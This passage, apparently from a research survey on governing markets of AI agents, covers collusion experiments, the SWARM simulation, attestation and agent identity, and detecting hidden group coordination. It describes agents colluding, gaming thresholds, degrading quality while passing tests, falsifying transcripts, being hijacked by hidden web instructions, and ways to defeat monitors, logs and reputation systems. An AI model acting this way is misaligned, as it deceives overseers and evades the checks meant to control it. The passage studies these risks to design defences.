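The governance graph came third of the eight and was only about 7% better than communication alone, though it produced the most equal gains. The mediator did better because it made cheating impossible in any trade that both parties handed over to it. It was also free to use, so an honest agent had no reason to refuse.

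A mediator of this kind wouldn't stop market division, which doesn't involve a broken promise. Its success may also be partly luck, because Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once. But where a protocol safeguard can rule out a breach, using it seems better than relying on fines afterwards.

Few agents used the complaints system, which charged them a fee to complain and a fine if the complaint failed. A penalty for false complaints may be necessary, as the trial of innocent GPT-5 suggested, but if it is too high, honest victims will stay silent.

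Ng and Shen's version of the graph could also punish a victim. It counted fewer than two completed trades in five rounds as a sign of misconduct, but an honest agent might have trouble trading because its neighbours cheated or others had spread lies about it.

### After the sanctions stop

None of these experiments shows whether agents go on competing after a regulator leaves. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would. Agents that were supposed to check one another's work had started to waive a rule they couldn't satisfy, and they kept waiving it after the researchers removed the incentive. Replacing one agent in a pair ended the collusion between them, but the remaining agent kept its old behaviour. Much of the collusion persisted through the agents' memory of their earlier dealings, and part of that memory was often enough to keep it going.

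The agents in *Institutional AI* also kept written plans and insights from round to round. If a firm was suspended for dividing the market, its agent could return five rounds later with the same notes. Clearing the notes might end the collusion, but it would also erase what the agent had learned from the fine. Researchers could compare clearing the notes with keeping them by switching off the Controller halfway through a run, clearing only some agents' notes, and seeing which firms divided the market again.

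## A simulated agent economy with taxes, audits and reputation

Many agent markets will have more than two firms, and more ways to cause harm than dividing up products. Researchers can simulate such markets with SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems), a program that lets them tax, audit or exclude agents and measure the effect on the whole population. In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) used it to compare seven small economies and concluded that strict rules often made agents poorer without making their interactions safer. But almost all the agents followed fixed scripts and couldn't respond to the rules, so the work is more useful as a way to measure harm than as evidence on whether taxes and audits reduce it.

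### A probability in place of a pass or fail

In SWARM, one agent proposes an interaction and another accepts or rejects it. Every interaction is either beneficial or harmful, but nobody can observe which. SWARM estimates the probability, p, that the interaction is beneficial and records that probability, whereas a conventional safety test would record a pass or a fail.

Suppose ten interactions have a p of 0.9 and another ten have a p of 0.55. A test with a threshold of 0.5 passes all twenty, even though the expected share of harmful interactions is 10% in the first group and 45% in the second.

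SWARM calculates p from four signals, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Task progress has a weight of 0.4. The other three have weights of 0.2 each: how often somebody had to redo the work, how often checkers rejected it or flagged a misused tool, and whether the other agent became more engaged. The weighted sum, v, gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−2v)). For example, good progress (0.8) with no repeated work, no rejections and no change in engagement gives v = 0.72 and p = 0.81. If somebody has to redo the work once, p drops to 0.71.

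This formula can only produce values from about 0.12 to 0.88, so the 0.9 in the example is slightly out of range. SWARM therefore assigns even a perfect interaction about a 12% probability of being harmful. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that they have not calibrated the formula against human judgements of real interactions.

An agent that makes no progress can also get a high score. If it avoids repeated work and rejections and fully engages the other agent, its p is 0.77, nearly as high as that of the productive agent above. SWARM's "deceptive" agents behave roughly like this, so SWARM probably underestimates harm where such agents are common.

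### Measuring a whole population

Aiersilan and Savitt define four measures:

- Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over accepted interactions, or the share of them that one should expect to be harmful.
- The quality gap is the average p of accepted interactions minus the average p of rejected ones. A negative gap indicates adverse selection, in which a market lets in the worse interactions and turns away the better ones.
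- Conditional loss is the proposer's average payoff from accepted interactions minus its average payoff from all of them. Despite the name, a positive figure is good.
- Spread is the average p of accepted interactions minus the average p of all of them, multiplied by the difference in value between a beneficial interaction and a harmful one.

If the agents accept all twenty interactions in the example, toxicity is 27.5%. If they accept only the first ten, toxicity is 10% and the quality gap is 0.35.

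In SWARM's basic set-up, a beneficial interaction earns the two agents 2 points between them, while a harmful one loses them 1 point and everybody else 2. The spread is then 3 × (0.9 − 0.725), or about 0.53, which is how much the filter adds to the pair's average gain per interaction. If the two agents share equally and face no other charges, the proposer gets half, so the conditional loss is about 0.26.

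These values also show why a market might need rules. At a p of 0.55, the two agents expect to gain 0.65 points while everybody else expects to lose 0.9, so both agents have a reason to go ahead with an interaction that does more harm than good.

### What each lever did

The seven economies had between five and ten agents each and ran for 20 periods. Honest agents mostly did good work, opportunistic ones put in little effort, deceptive ones inflated their scores and adversarial ones tried to cause harm. Aiersilan and Savitt ran each economy five times. They also varied one lever at a time while holding the others constant, with these results:

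| Lever | Setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | None | 29.4% | 136 |
| | 10% | 30.0% | 109 |
| | 30% | 31.3% | 72 |
| Random audits | None | 29.9% | 112 |
| | Half of interactions | 30.0% | 107 |
| Circuit breaker, which freezes an agent above a set toxicity | 20% | 33.5% | 38 |
| | 35% | 30.0% | 109 |
| | 50% | 33.3% | 144 |
| | 80% | 32.7% | 147 |
| Reputation lost each period | None | 29.2% | 118 |
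| | 30% | 30.3% | 108 |
| Share of the harm charged to each agent | None | 31.5% | 262 |
| | Half | 31.5% | 97 |
| | All | 31.5% | −68 |

Welfare is the agents' combined payoff. The charge for harm comes from a different economy, so its welfare figures aren't comparable with the others.

Only the circuit breaker clearly reduced harm. A limit of 35% lowered toxicity by almost three percentage points compared with a limit of 80%, but it also lowered welfare by about a quarter. A limit of 20% was worse on both measures, probably because it also froze honest agents, whose average p of about 0.74 means a toxicity of 26%.

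The tax reduced welfare and slightly increased toxicity. The welfare figure apparently leaves out tax revenue, which a real marketplace could spend or return to its users. Audits made almost no difference.

Agents did best when they kept their whole reputation from one period to the next. This may simply be because SWARM counts reputation as part of each agent's payoff, so erasing some of it automatically lowers welfare. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest instead that losing reputation discourages cooperative agents, but the agents are scripted and can't become discouraged.

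The fall in welfare to −68 is partly an artefact of the formula, which charges the two agents separately for harm. When each is charged for all of it, the harm is counted twice. When each is charged for half, it is counted once, and welfare is still 97. The welfare figure of 262 leaves out the harm to everybody else. SWARM's website describes a similarly misleading result, in which populations with only 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones. This advantage disappeared once each agent was charged for at least half the harm.

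The headline comparison between strict rules and no rules is also confounded, because the strict economy had an adversarial agent, an additional opportunistic one and different payoffs. Toxicity was 30.0% in both economies, and welfare was 40% lower under strict rules. Keeping toxicity at the same level despite worse participants might even count as a success.

SWARM can also require agents to stake a deposit, which they lose if they break the rules, and can penalise pairs of agents that interact suspiciously often. Aiersilan and Savitt didn't vary either measure, so their results don't show what effect each one has. SWARM's documentation describes staking as a way to filter out agents with too little capital, but this wouldn't necessarily filter out dishonest agents, since a well-funded fraudster could afford the deposit more easily than a small honest firm.

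The documentation also reports that economies collapse once the adversarial share of their agents reaches a threshold somewhere between 37.5% and 50%, and that adjusting the rules delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. In one of the seven economies, half of the eight agents were adversarial, and all interactions eventually stopped. Its toxicity was still only 30.8%, because the measure covers only accepted interactions, and there were none after the market shut down. Judging a market by its toxicity therefore also requires checking how many interactions still take place.

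### Agents that cannot respond

A tax or a fine is supposed to reduce harm by giving agents a reason to behave differently, but the scripted agents could not change their behaviour in response. The charge for harm changed only what they earned, so toxicity was identical to four decimal places at every level of the charge. This is not evidence that such charges fail. In the simulated market with two firms, language-model agents colluded less once a regulator could fine them.

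A separate simulation gives some idea of what happens when agents can adapt. Aiersilan and Savitt combined the charge for harm with a rule that adjusted how good an interaction had to be before agents accepted it. At the highest charge, toxicity was 34% lower and welfare 137% higher than with a fixed rule. Agents that learned to improve their work after a rejection did better than those that didn't, whatever the charge. Aiersilan and Savitt report these results only in summary.

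### Gaming the pass mark

Some of SWARM's scripts were written to exploit the rules. "Threshold dancers" try to stay just within the limit at which the circuit breaker would freeze them. An economy with three of them had the highest welfare of the seven economies, 355, but also a toxicity of 35.3%. Its limit was a very permissive 80%, so a stricter one might have frozen some of them.

In another test, a simulated agent kept modifying itself to reduce its costs. Over 579 interactions, it built up a good record, then let its quality slip and finally did poor work. By the end, it had cut its cost per interaction by 98%. It still passed every conventional test, including one that measured how often other agents accepted its work. The measures based on p detected the decline, showing rising toxicity and more variable quality.

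This shows the advantage of keeping the probabilities, because an agent whose p falls from 0.85 to 0.55 still passes a threshold of 0.5, even though its toxicity triples from 15% to 45%. But the agent was gaming the conventional tests and had no reward for gaming p. Once p determines what an agent earns, the agent has a reason to look for interactions that score well but achieve nothing, like the one with a p of 0.77 above. Researchers could test this by rewarding a language-model agent for a high p and having people judge its work independently.

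### What the live models add

Aiersilan and Savitt also ran three small experiments with language models that are old by current standards. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B made 305 proposals, about eight times as many as scripted agents, and earned similar payoffs. SWARM can evidently score language models' behaviour, but this doesn't show that its levers would change it.

Two Claude 3.5 models received instructions to behave badly in 54 episodes, and none of 19 statistical comparisons found a significant effect. With so few episodes, the comparisons could easily have missed a moderate effect. Agents instructed to be safe scored slightly worse than others because their cautious language led the scoring program to rate the other agents as less cooperative. An agent could therefore lower its own score by questioning a suspicious deal.

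In the third experiment, GPT-4o mini rejected about 73 of 80 trades in a market that contained deceptive agents. Aiersilan and Savitt interpret this as a rational response to the risk of fraud. But the model might also reject most trades in an honest market, which would be easy to check.

### General intelligence from a market of specialists

SWARM draws on a broader proposal, *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents. For example, one agent could produce a financial analysis by asking a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to calculate the trends, even if none of the four could do the whole job alone.

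Their argument is partly economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies will use cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. General capability could then grow gradually as agents find one another, or jump when somebody introduces a better way to coordinate them. Since no single developer would have built this capability, it might go unnoticed at first.

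The other part of the argument, that individual models are limited, has weakened. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could handle only software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was sixteen hours or more, at a 50% success rate. There is less reason to divide a job among several agents if one model can do all of it, though using specialists may still be cheaper.

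In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues propose designing agent markets that are insulated from the internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, with only a few monitored channels to the outside. People would approve an agent's outputs before they affect the outside world. The paper classifies markets by whether they are sealed off from the human economy (impermeable) or connected to it (permeable), and by whether people design them or they arise spontaneously. It treats a permeable, spontaneous market as the default outcome.

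Inside the market, they would combine many of the levers in SWARM with others:

- An agent that adds information to a shared database would pay a fee that rises with how much of it the database already contains, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everybody.
- An agent would stake a deposit before a high-risk task and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence.
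- Circuit breakers would start with small measures, such as higher fees for one fast-moving group, and pause the whole market only if necessary.
- Agents that handle data and agents that run code would work in separate sub-markets and communicate through a monitored gateway.

The market rules are the first of four layers of defence. The second is a minimum standard of safety for each agent, including a reliable way to stop it. The third is monitoring by people and software, and the fourth is outside regulation through liability, insurance and international agreements. Tomašev and colleagues argue that imperfect layers can be robust together if they fail for different reasons.

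They report no experiments and concede that many of the measures still need to be developed. SWARM has since tested simple versions of taxes, circuit breakers, reputation and charges for harm, mostly on scripted agents. It did not test insulation, insurance, graduated circuit breakers or separate sub-markets.

### Objections to a designed market

Insulating agents makes them less useful, because they create value by affecting the real world and every channel for doing so is also a possible way out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face first found one another through an approved service for installing software, which suggests that a few permitted channels can be enough for a leak.

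Human reviewers may not keep up either. If agents propose 10,000 actions an hour and each takes two minutes to check, the market needs about 333 people checking at once. They would probably start approving actions without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that capable agents could deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

A sandbox might also give false reassurance. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) lists three standard criticisms of sandboxing: an AI system could fake obedience until its release, it could break out, or its early behaviour might not predict what a more advanced version would do. The third is a concern even when agents are honest, particularly in a market whose abilities grow as new members join.

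To stop agents from staying just below a known limit ("threshold dancing"), Tomašev and colleagues recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret. This would make the tactic harder, but an agent's owner can't easily contest a penalty under a secret rule. Tax authorities face a similar problem, and they publish the law but keep secret how they choose which returns to audit. An agent market could likewise publish its rules and keep secret how it chooses which agents to audit.

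Competition could also drive out safer agents. Suppose a safety check adds 5p to a task that costs 50p. Customers who can't see the difference will choose the cheaper agent, and the safer one may leave the market. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but admit that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance. Customers would also have little reason to pay extra when the harm falls on somebody else, so the certificates might have to be compulsory.

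Tomašev and colleagues argue that a market may nevertheless be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see transactions more easily than they can interpret a model's internal reasoning. That advantage depends on someone examining the transactions, and OpenAI did not examine its agents' message board in time. It also depends on who runs the market, since an operator could act in its own interest. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a patchwork AGI might capture the market's controls.

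## What attestation can prove about an agent and its behaviour

The operator of an agent market can't limit each company's requests without knowing which agents belong to which company. Reputation scores also mean little if an agent can drop a bad name and return under a new one. Measures like these depend on attestations, most of which are signed with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but this doesn't show that the statement is true.

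### Four claims about an agent

Suppose a sixth restaurant chain wants its agent to buy tomatoes in the online marketplace described earlier. The operator might want evidence for four claims:

| Claim | Who could sign it | What the operator learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: this chain answers for the agent | A bank or identity service that has checked the chain | Whom to bill, suspend or sue | What the agent runs and how it behaves |
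| Integrity: the agent runs this code and this model | Secure hardware in the agent's machine | Whether the software matches a known version | Whether that version is safe |
| Record: the agent made these trades | Software between the agent and its tools, or its trading partners | What the agent did, where somebody recorded it | Anything outside the record |
| Behaviour: the agent keeps its contracts | An evaluator, or past trading partners | How it behaved in tests or earlier dealings | How it will behave in this market |

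*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company, from "certification", which covers the agent's properties and behaviour. Most existing tools deal with identity. According to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, these tools authenticate an agent's "container", such as its access token, and not the model or instructions inside. The paper also cites an industry survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys, so a valid key didn't show which agent had used it.

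Identity is also harder to establish when agents hire other agents. Suppose the chain lets its agent spend £10,000, the agent gives a delivery agent £500 to book a lorry, and the delivery agent pays a third agent £20 to plan the route. Each grant of authority should be narrower than the last, and signed so that anyone can trace the third agent back to the chain. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove who authorised an action at the third or fourth step. Online services also describe permissions in different ways, so software can't reliably tell whether one grant is narrower than another.

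### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets one computer prove to another, over a network, what software it is running. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a common vocabulary for it in 2023 as RFC 9334. The document, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines roles and messages but no particular protocol. For the sixth chain, the process could work like this:

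1. The developer of the agent's software publishes "reference values", which are fingerprints of the approved code, model and instructions. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different number.
2. The chain applies to join. A "verifier", a service that the marketplace trusts, sends the chain's machine a random number that it has never used before.
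3. The chain's machine is the "attester". A protected part of it, which the agent's software can't alter, takes fingerprints of the code, model and instructions. It signs them together with the random number, using a key that stays in the hardware. This signed package is the "evidence".
4. The verifier confirms that the key belongs to genuine hardware, usually by checking a certificate from the manufacturer. It then checks the random number and compares the fingerprints with the reference values.
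5. The verifier signs a result. The marketplace, the "relying party", applies its own rules to this result and decides whether to admit the agent.

The random number prevents a replay. Without it, the chain could run the approved software on Monday, save the evidence, install something else on Tuesday and send Monday's evidence again. Monday's evidence can't contain a number that the verifier chose on Tuesday. But the chain could still change the software a minute after passing the check, so if the marketplace repeats the check every hour, a change can go unnoticed for up to an hour.

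The chain could also reuse the verifier's result. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the agent keeps the signed result and shows it to several marketplaces. In the background-check model, each marketplace receives the agent's evidence and forwards it to a verifier. A saved result is quicker to check but may be out of date.

Passing the attestation check isn't enough for admission. A company may allow only its own laptops onto its network, even if others are healthy and of an approved make. Likewise, the marketplace still needs to know who will pay for the tomatoes an agent orders.

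The result is also only as informative as the reference values it is compared with. If the chain wrote the agent's instructions and supplied their fingerprint, a match proves only that the agent is running the instructions the chain supplied. Someone independent has to read those instructions before a match can reassure the growers.

### Records that the agent can't rewrite

A signed log can show what an agent did after it was admitted. In a common design, every entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 40, the fingerprint stored in entry 41 no longer matches it.

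The chain could get round this by recalculating every entry from 40 onwards. To prevent that, the chain could be required to send the latest fingerprint to the marketplace every hour. A rewritten log would then contradict the fingerprint the marketplace holds, though the chain could still alter entries from the past hour.

A log's reliability depends on who writes its entries. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes placing a software layer between an agent and its tools. Each time the agent uses a tool, the layer produces a signed receipt that separate audit agents can read. These receipts are more reliable than the agent's own account of its actions, especially since OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. The paper claims that no operation can escape detection because every valid use of a tool passes through the layer. That holds only if the agent has no other way to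 act and can't tamper with the layer.

Even a complete log may not reveal what an action meant. The agents that attacked Hugging Face initially communicated through a service they were allowed to use for installing software. Receipts would probably have recorded these messages as ordinary uses of an approved tool.

Trading partners' logs provide a partly independent check. If the chain's log omits an order that appears in a grower's log, an investigator can see that one of the logs is wrong. But if the two are colluding, they can both leave the order out. Otsuka and colleagues note that companies also lack a widely adopted standard for making their logs compatible.

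### Proving which model produced an answer

Many agents rent a model from another company. The chain's hardware can fingerprint the chain's own code and instructions, but not a model on that company's servers, so the company could charge for a large model and secretly answer with a cheaper one.

The provider could run the model in a "trusted execution environment", an area of a chip designed to keep even the machine's owner from interfering, and attest to it in the same way. Anyone relying on the chain then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

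A cryptographic proof would avoid that. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model, then proves mathematically that running this model on the chain's question gives this answer. A zero-knowledge proof can do so without revealing the model. But the proof has to cover the model's arithmetic, and proving a calculation takes much more computation than doing it. A model with ten billion parameters performs roughly twenty billion operations for each token it writes, or about ten trillion for an answer of 500 tokens. The current overhead at scale is uncertain, and Otsuka and colleagues list measuring it across large fleets of agents as future research. They also describe SVIP, a scheme that instead derives an identifying signal from the model's internal state.

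Customers could save money by demanding proofs for only a random sample of answers. If a provider uses a cheaper model for one answer in ten, checking 50 random answers will catch it more than 99% of the time, provided it can't tell beforehand which answers will be checked. Sampling suits a long-running service better than a single large payment, where one substituted answer could cause the entire loss.

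Grigor and Martinovic (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, consider a different risk: the company hosting an agent might tamper with the agent's model, inputs or outputs. They built a trading agent that produces a proof for each decision, using secure hardware and "web proofs", which show that data came from a particular online service. A web proof can confirm that an answer came from the model provider, but by itself it can't show which model the provider ran.

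### Proposals and standards in 2026

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system an ID. An instance is roughly one user's session and its history. The ID would include a unique identifier, information such as past incidents, and links to any agents the instance created. In one example, a user's agent starts several sub-agents at different companies to make scam calls. If the telephone service required IDs, investigators could follow the links from a sub-agent back to the original agent and its user.

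An ID of this kind has to withstand alteration, forgery, and theft, in which an agent attaches somebody else's genuine ID to its own messages. Signatures deal with alteration and forgery, but preventing theft requires tying the ID to each output. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people.

Standards bodies are adapting existing standards to AI agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and other companies, uses those for software identity and permissions and defines no new protocol. At the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), a working-group meeting in June, one of the draft's editors argued that AI is software and that the field is "not starting from scratch". The group has since adopted the draft, an early step towards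 publication. The agenda of the IETF's 126th meeting listed attesting running software and proving authority at each step of a delegation only as proposals for new work.

NIST (2026), the US national standards institute, asked for comments on identifying agents, authorising them and auditing their actions. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans a project to demonstrate the technology.

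Researchers have tested a few schemes that attest to something closer to an agent's behaviour. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram could attach an attestation that its reply had passed through an open-source safety filter. Ordinary software added the attestation, so the language model couldn't make one up. The attestation proves that the filter ran, but not that it catches every harmful reply.

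*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation in which software checks an agent's model, tools and instructions just before it runs, and blocks the agent if any have changed. The software doesn't sign the checks or repeat them for other agents that a request reaches later. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) combines the architecture of RFC 9334 with records of an agent's actions. The IETF published a standard format for attestation claims in 2025, but its formats for verifiers' results were still drafts in May 2026.

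### Genuine agents that misbehave

All five original tomato buyers could pass the sixth chain's entry check and still collude to offer £1.60 a kilo. They could do so without any change to their code, model or instructions, so every fingerprint would match.

An outsider can also hijack an agent without changing its software. If the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions, it may follow them while its credentials remain valid. Repeating the attestation wouldn't reveal this unless it also covered what the agent had read, and even then somebody would have to judge whether the text was harmful.

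Evaluations and reputations describe an agent's conduct directly, but that conduct depends on the other agents it meets. In the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, agents overcharged much less when paired with a simpler program than when paired with a similar agent. An agent that built its reputation among simple programs would therefore look much safer than it was. Chan and colleagues also warn that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated as the agent continues to operate. A certificate should therefore list the test conditions and expire when the agent's model or memory changes substantially.

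The certifier may be unreliable too. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks. A 2009 study cited by Chan and colleagues found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A likely reason is that untrustworthy sites had more to gain from the certificate.

Colluding agents can give themselves good reputations by vouching for one another. Suppose ten real customers give a seller's agent an average of two stars out of five. If forty accomplices each give it five stars, its average rises to 4.4. Accepting ratings only after a completed sale makes this harder, but accomplices can trade with one another. If the marketplace charges a 2% commission, forty fake sales of £100 each cost them £80 in total. The marketplace could count all ratings from one owner as a single rating if it knew which agents had the same owner.

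### What it costs to keep out fake participants

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants. Signed votes don't prevent this, because an attacker can create as many keys as it likes. Seven honest agents can tolerate at most three faulty ones, so an attacker that can register agents for free needs only four fakes to defeat the protocol's guarantee. With 1,000 honest agents, it needs 500. Otsuka and colleagues point out that copying an agent takes only computing power, whereas someone who wants human accomplices has to recruit them.

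Similar attacks are already profitable. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and streaming them from fake accounts.

Identity checks raise the price of each fake voter. If setting up a company and getting it verified costs £300, four fake voters cost £1,200 and 500 cost £150,000. That expense may deter a prankster, but not a buyer who stands to gain £1 million. The marketplace must also count votes by owner, or one verified company could register four agents in its own name and cast four votes. Tying each credential to secure hardware forces an attacker to pay for machines, but the attacker can still buy several. None of these checks detects real companies that collude.

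The checks also reduce privacy. Services could use an agent's ID to track it across sites, as they use cookies to track people, and a government could force a company to reveal who is behind an agent. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowers. Evidence about an agent's software can also help attackers find machines that run a vulnerable version.

One compromise is to show other agents only an identifier, like a car's number plate, while an intermediary keeps the owner's name and discloses it only under agreed conditions. Another is Direct Anonymous Attestation, which lets a machine prove that it belongs to a large approved set without revealing which member it is. But if nobody can link two such proofs, one machine could pose as several. To prevent this, an owner could have only one pseudonym in each marketplace, different from the ones used elsewhere.

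*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace unregistered agents. An investigator places distinctive content where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for that content. In tests, simple markers worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. The method depends on the supplier's help, so it would be of little use against somebody who runs a model privately.

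Strict checks may also shut out small developers. Large companies have staff to manage credentials, but a hobbyist with a safe agent may be unable to meet the same requirements. Otsuka and colleagues argue that such rules reward resources rather than trustworthiness, and push the excluded agents into unmonitored channels. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, which automated the issue of security certificates to websites. But making IDs easier for hobbyists to get also makes them easier for attackers to get. The marketplace could therefore accept these easily obtained IDs for small orders and require full verification for votes and large trades.

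### Attesting a group

RFC 9334 includes a limited form of group attestation for a "composite device", such as a network router made of several modules that each produce evidence about themselves. A lead module collects this evidence, adds a description of how the modules fit together, and sends everything to the verifier. A company with ten agents could do much the same, using a trusted program to report each agent's software and permissions, as well as which agents can exchange messages.

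It is hard to prove that the description is complete. A router has a fixed set of slots, but agents can start sub-agents or find a channel that nobody listed. A description of OpenAI's test before the attack on Hugging Face might have listed thousands of isolated agents with access to a package store, without showing that the store connected them. Evidence that the network blocks every unlisted connection would help, but the agents could still have connected through the store, which was presumably listed.

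Even a complete description of a group of agents doesn't establish how its members behave together. Developers can test only a sample of the possible combinations, and a group's certificate may no longer apply once a new member joins. Chan and colleagues suggest giving a system made up of several instances its own ID, linked to its members' IDs. This would help an investigator find the members after an incident, but it wouldn't certify their joint behaviour.

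*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a design for agents on high-performance computers. It attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job, and looks for correlations between agents across a cluster. Finding these correlations is easier when one operator can observe the whole cluster.

In the tomato market, no chain can observe the other chains' agents, so the marketplace or an independent auditor would have to combine the records. Whoever did this could then sign a statement that last month's offers moved together no more closely than the supply of tomatoes would explain. The signature would show who made the comparison and, if the statement included fingerprints of the records, which data they used, but not whether the comparison could distinguish collusion from a surplus.

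## Detecting group behaviour that no single agent shows

An auditor who combines the records of several agents still has to know what kind of pattern to look for. Suppose three agents each publish a 0 or a 1 every hour. The first two choose at random. The third publishes the "exclusive or" of their bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Only four combinations can then occur, and each turns up a quarter of the time:

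| First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the three agents publishes a 1 half the time, like a fair coin. Any two agents' bits also look unrelated, because all four combinations are equally common. An auditor who tests every agent and every pair will therefore find no pattern, even though the first two bits always determine the third.

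### The cost of checking larger groups

About 1,200 agents joined the message board that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A group of that size contains 719,400 pairs, so a test that flags one innocent pair in a thousand would flag about 719 of them. It contains about 287 million triples, of which the same test would flag about 287,000. There are about 86 billion groups of four.

A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but needs more data. Three unrelated agents obey the exclusive-or rule half the time, so the chance that they obey it ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Among 287 million triples, about 280,000 would do so by chance. After 35 rounds, the expected number of triples that have always obeyed the rule by chance falls below 0.01, so a triple that has never broken it is almost certainly coordinated.

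Real coordination is unlikely to be so exact. If the third agent follows the rule only 60% of the time, an auditor with the same tolerance for false alarms needs about a thousand rounds to have a 50% chance of noticing. The auditor also has to think of testing for this rule, out of many possible ones.

### Information that agents provide only together

One way to avoid guessing the rule is to measure how well some agents' behaviour predicts that of others. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables X and Y, it is

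I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

where the sum runs over every combination of values. The result is 0 bits if X and Y are independent, and 1 bit if X reveals the outcome of a fair coin toss Y. When two sources provide information about a target, the part that each provides by itself is called redundancy, and the part that they provide only jointly is called synergy.

| How the third agent chooses its bit | Information from the first agent | Information from the second agent | Information from both together |
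|---|---|---|---|
| It tosses its own coin | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| All three agents copy one public signal | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit, all redundancy |
| It takes the exclusive or | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit, all synergy |

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in a guessing game. Ten agents each name a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents are in the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

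Agents that all reason alike do badly at this game. If the target is 500 and all ten guess 60, the total is too high. If all ten then drop to 40, the total is too low, and they may go back and forth indefinitely. But if five stay at 60 while the other five drop to 40, they win. The group therefore needs its members to behave differently from one another, though nobody has assigned them roles.

Riedl ran 600 games with GPT-4.1, 200 with each of three sets of instructions. The first only explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

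The instructions did not significantly change how often the groups won, but they changed how the agents coordinated. Personas gave agents more stable individual habits, and the instruction to think about others strengthened the differences between agents. The current guesses of three agents combined reliably helped predict the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. But the third agent's guess added almost no information beyond the best pair's, so the coordination in this game was not hidden from pairwise tests as the exclusive-or rule is.

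Riedl checked whether the synergy was an accident of the data by comparing it with the synergy in shuffled versions of the same games. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others. Synergy was higher in the real games than in the shuffled ones under all three sets of instructions.

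That result comes from pooling hundreds of games. Each game was tested for whether the group's error predicted its own future values better than the individual guesses did. Only about 3.5% of games passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The pooled evidence may still be sound, but an auditor could not rely on this test to judge a single group.

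Detection is difficult partly because short records exaggerate mutual information. Two agents that toss coins for ten rounds will appear to share a little under a tenth of a bit, because their tosses rarely balance exactly. Riedl corrected for this and grouped the guesses into two categories, but the correction matters more in larger groups.

Synergy also isn't evidence of wrongdoing. In Riedl's games, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both tended to win more often. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this to mean that a group needs both shared aims and different roles. This measure would therefore give similar results for a good team and a capable cartel. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proposes a framework for assessing what goal, if any, a group appears to pursue. One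 application is to debates in which two AI systems argue opposite sides to help a human judge. Such debates depend on the systems remaining opponents, and would fail if they began to pursue a shared goal other than the truth.

### Reading the models' internal signals

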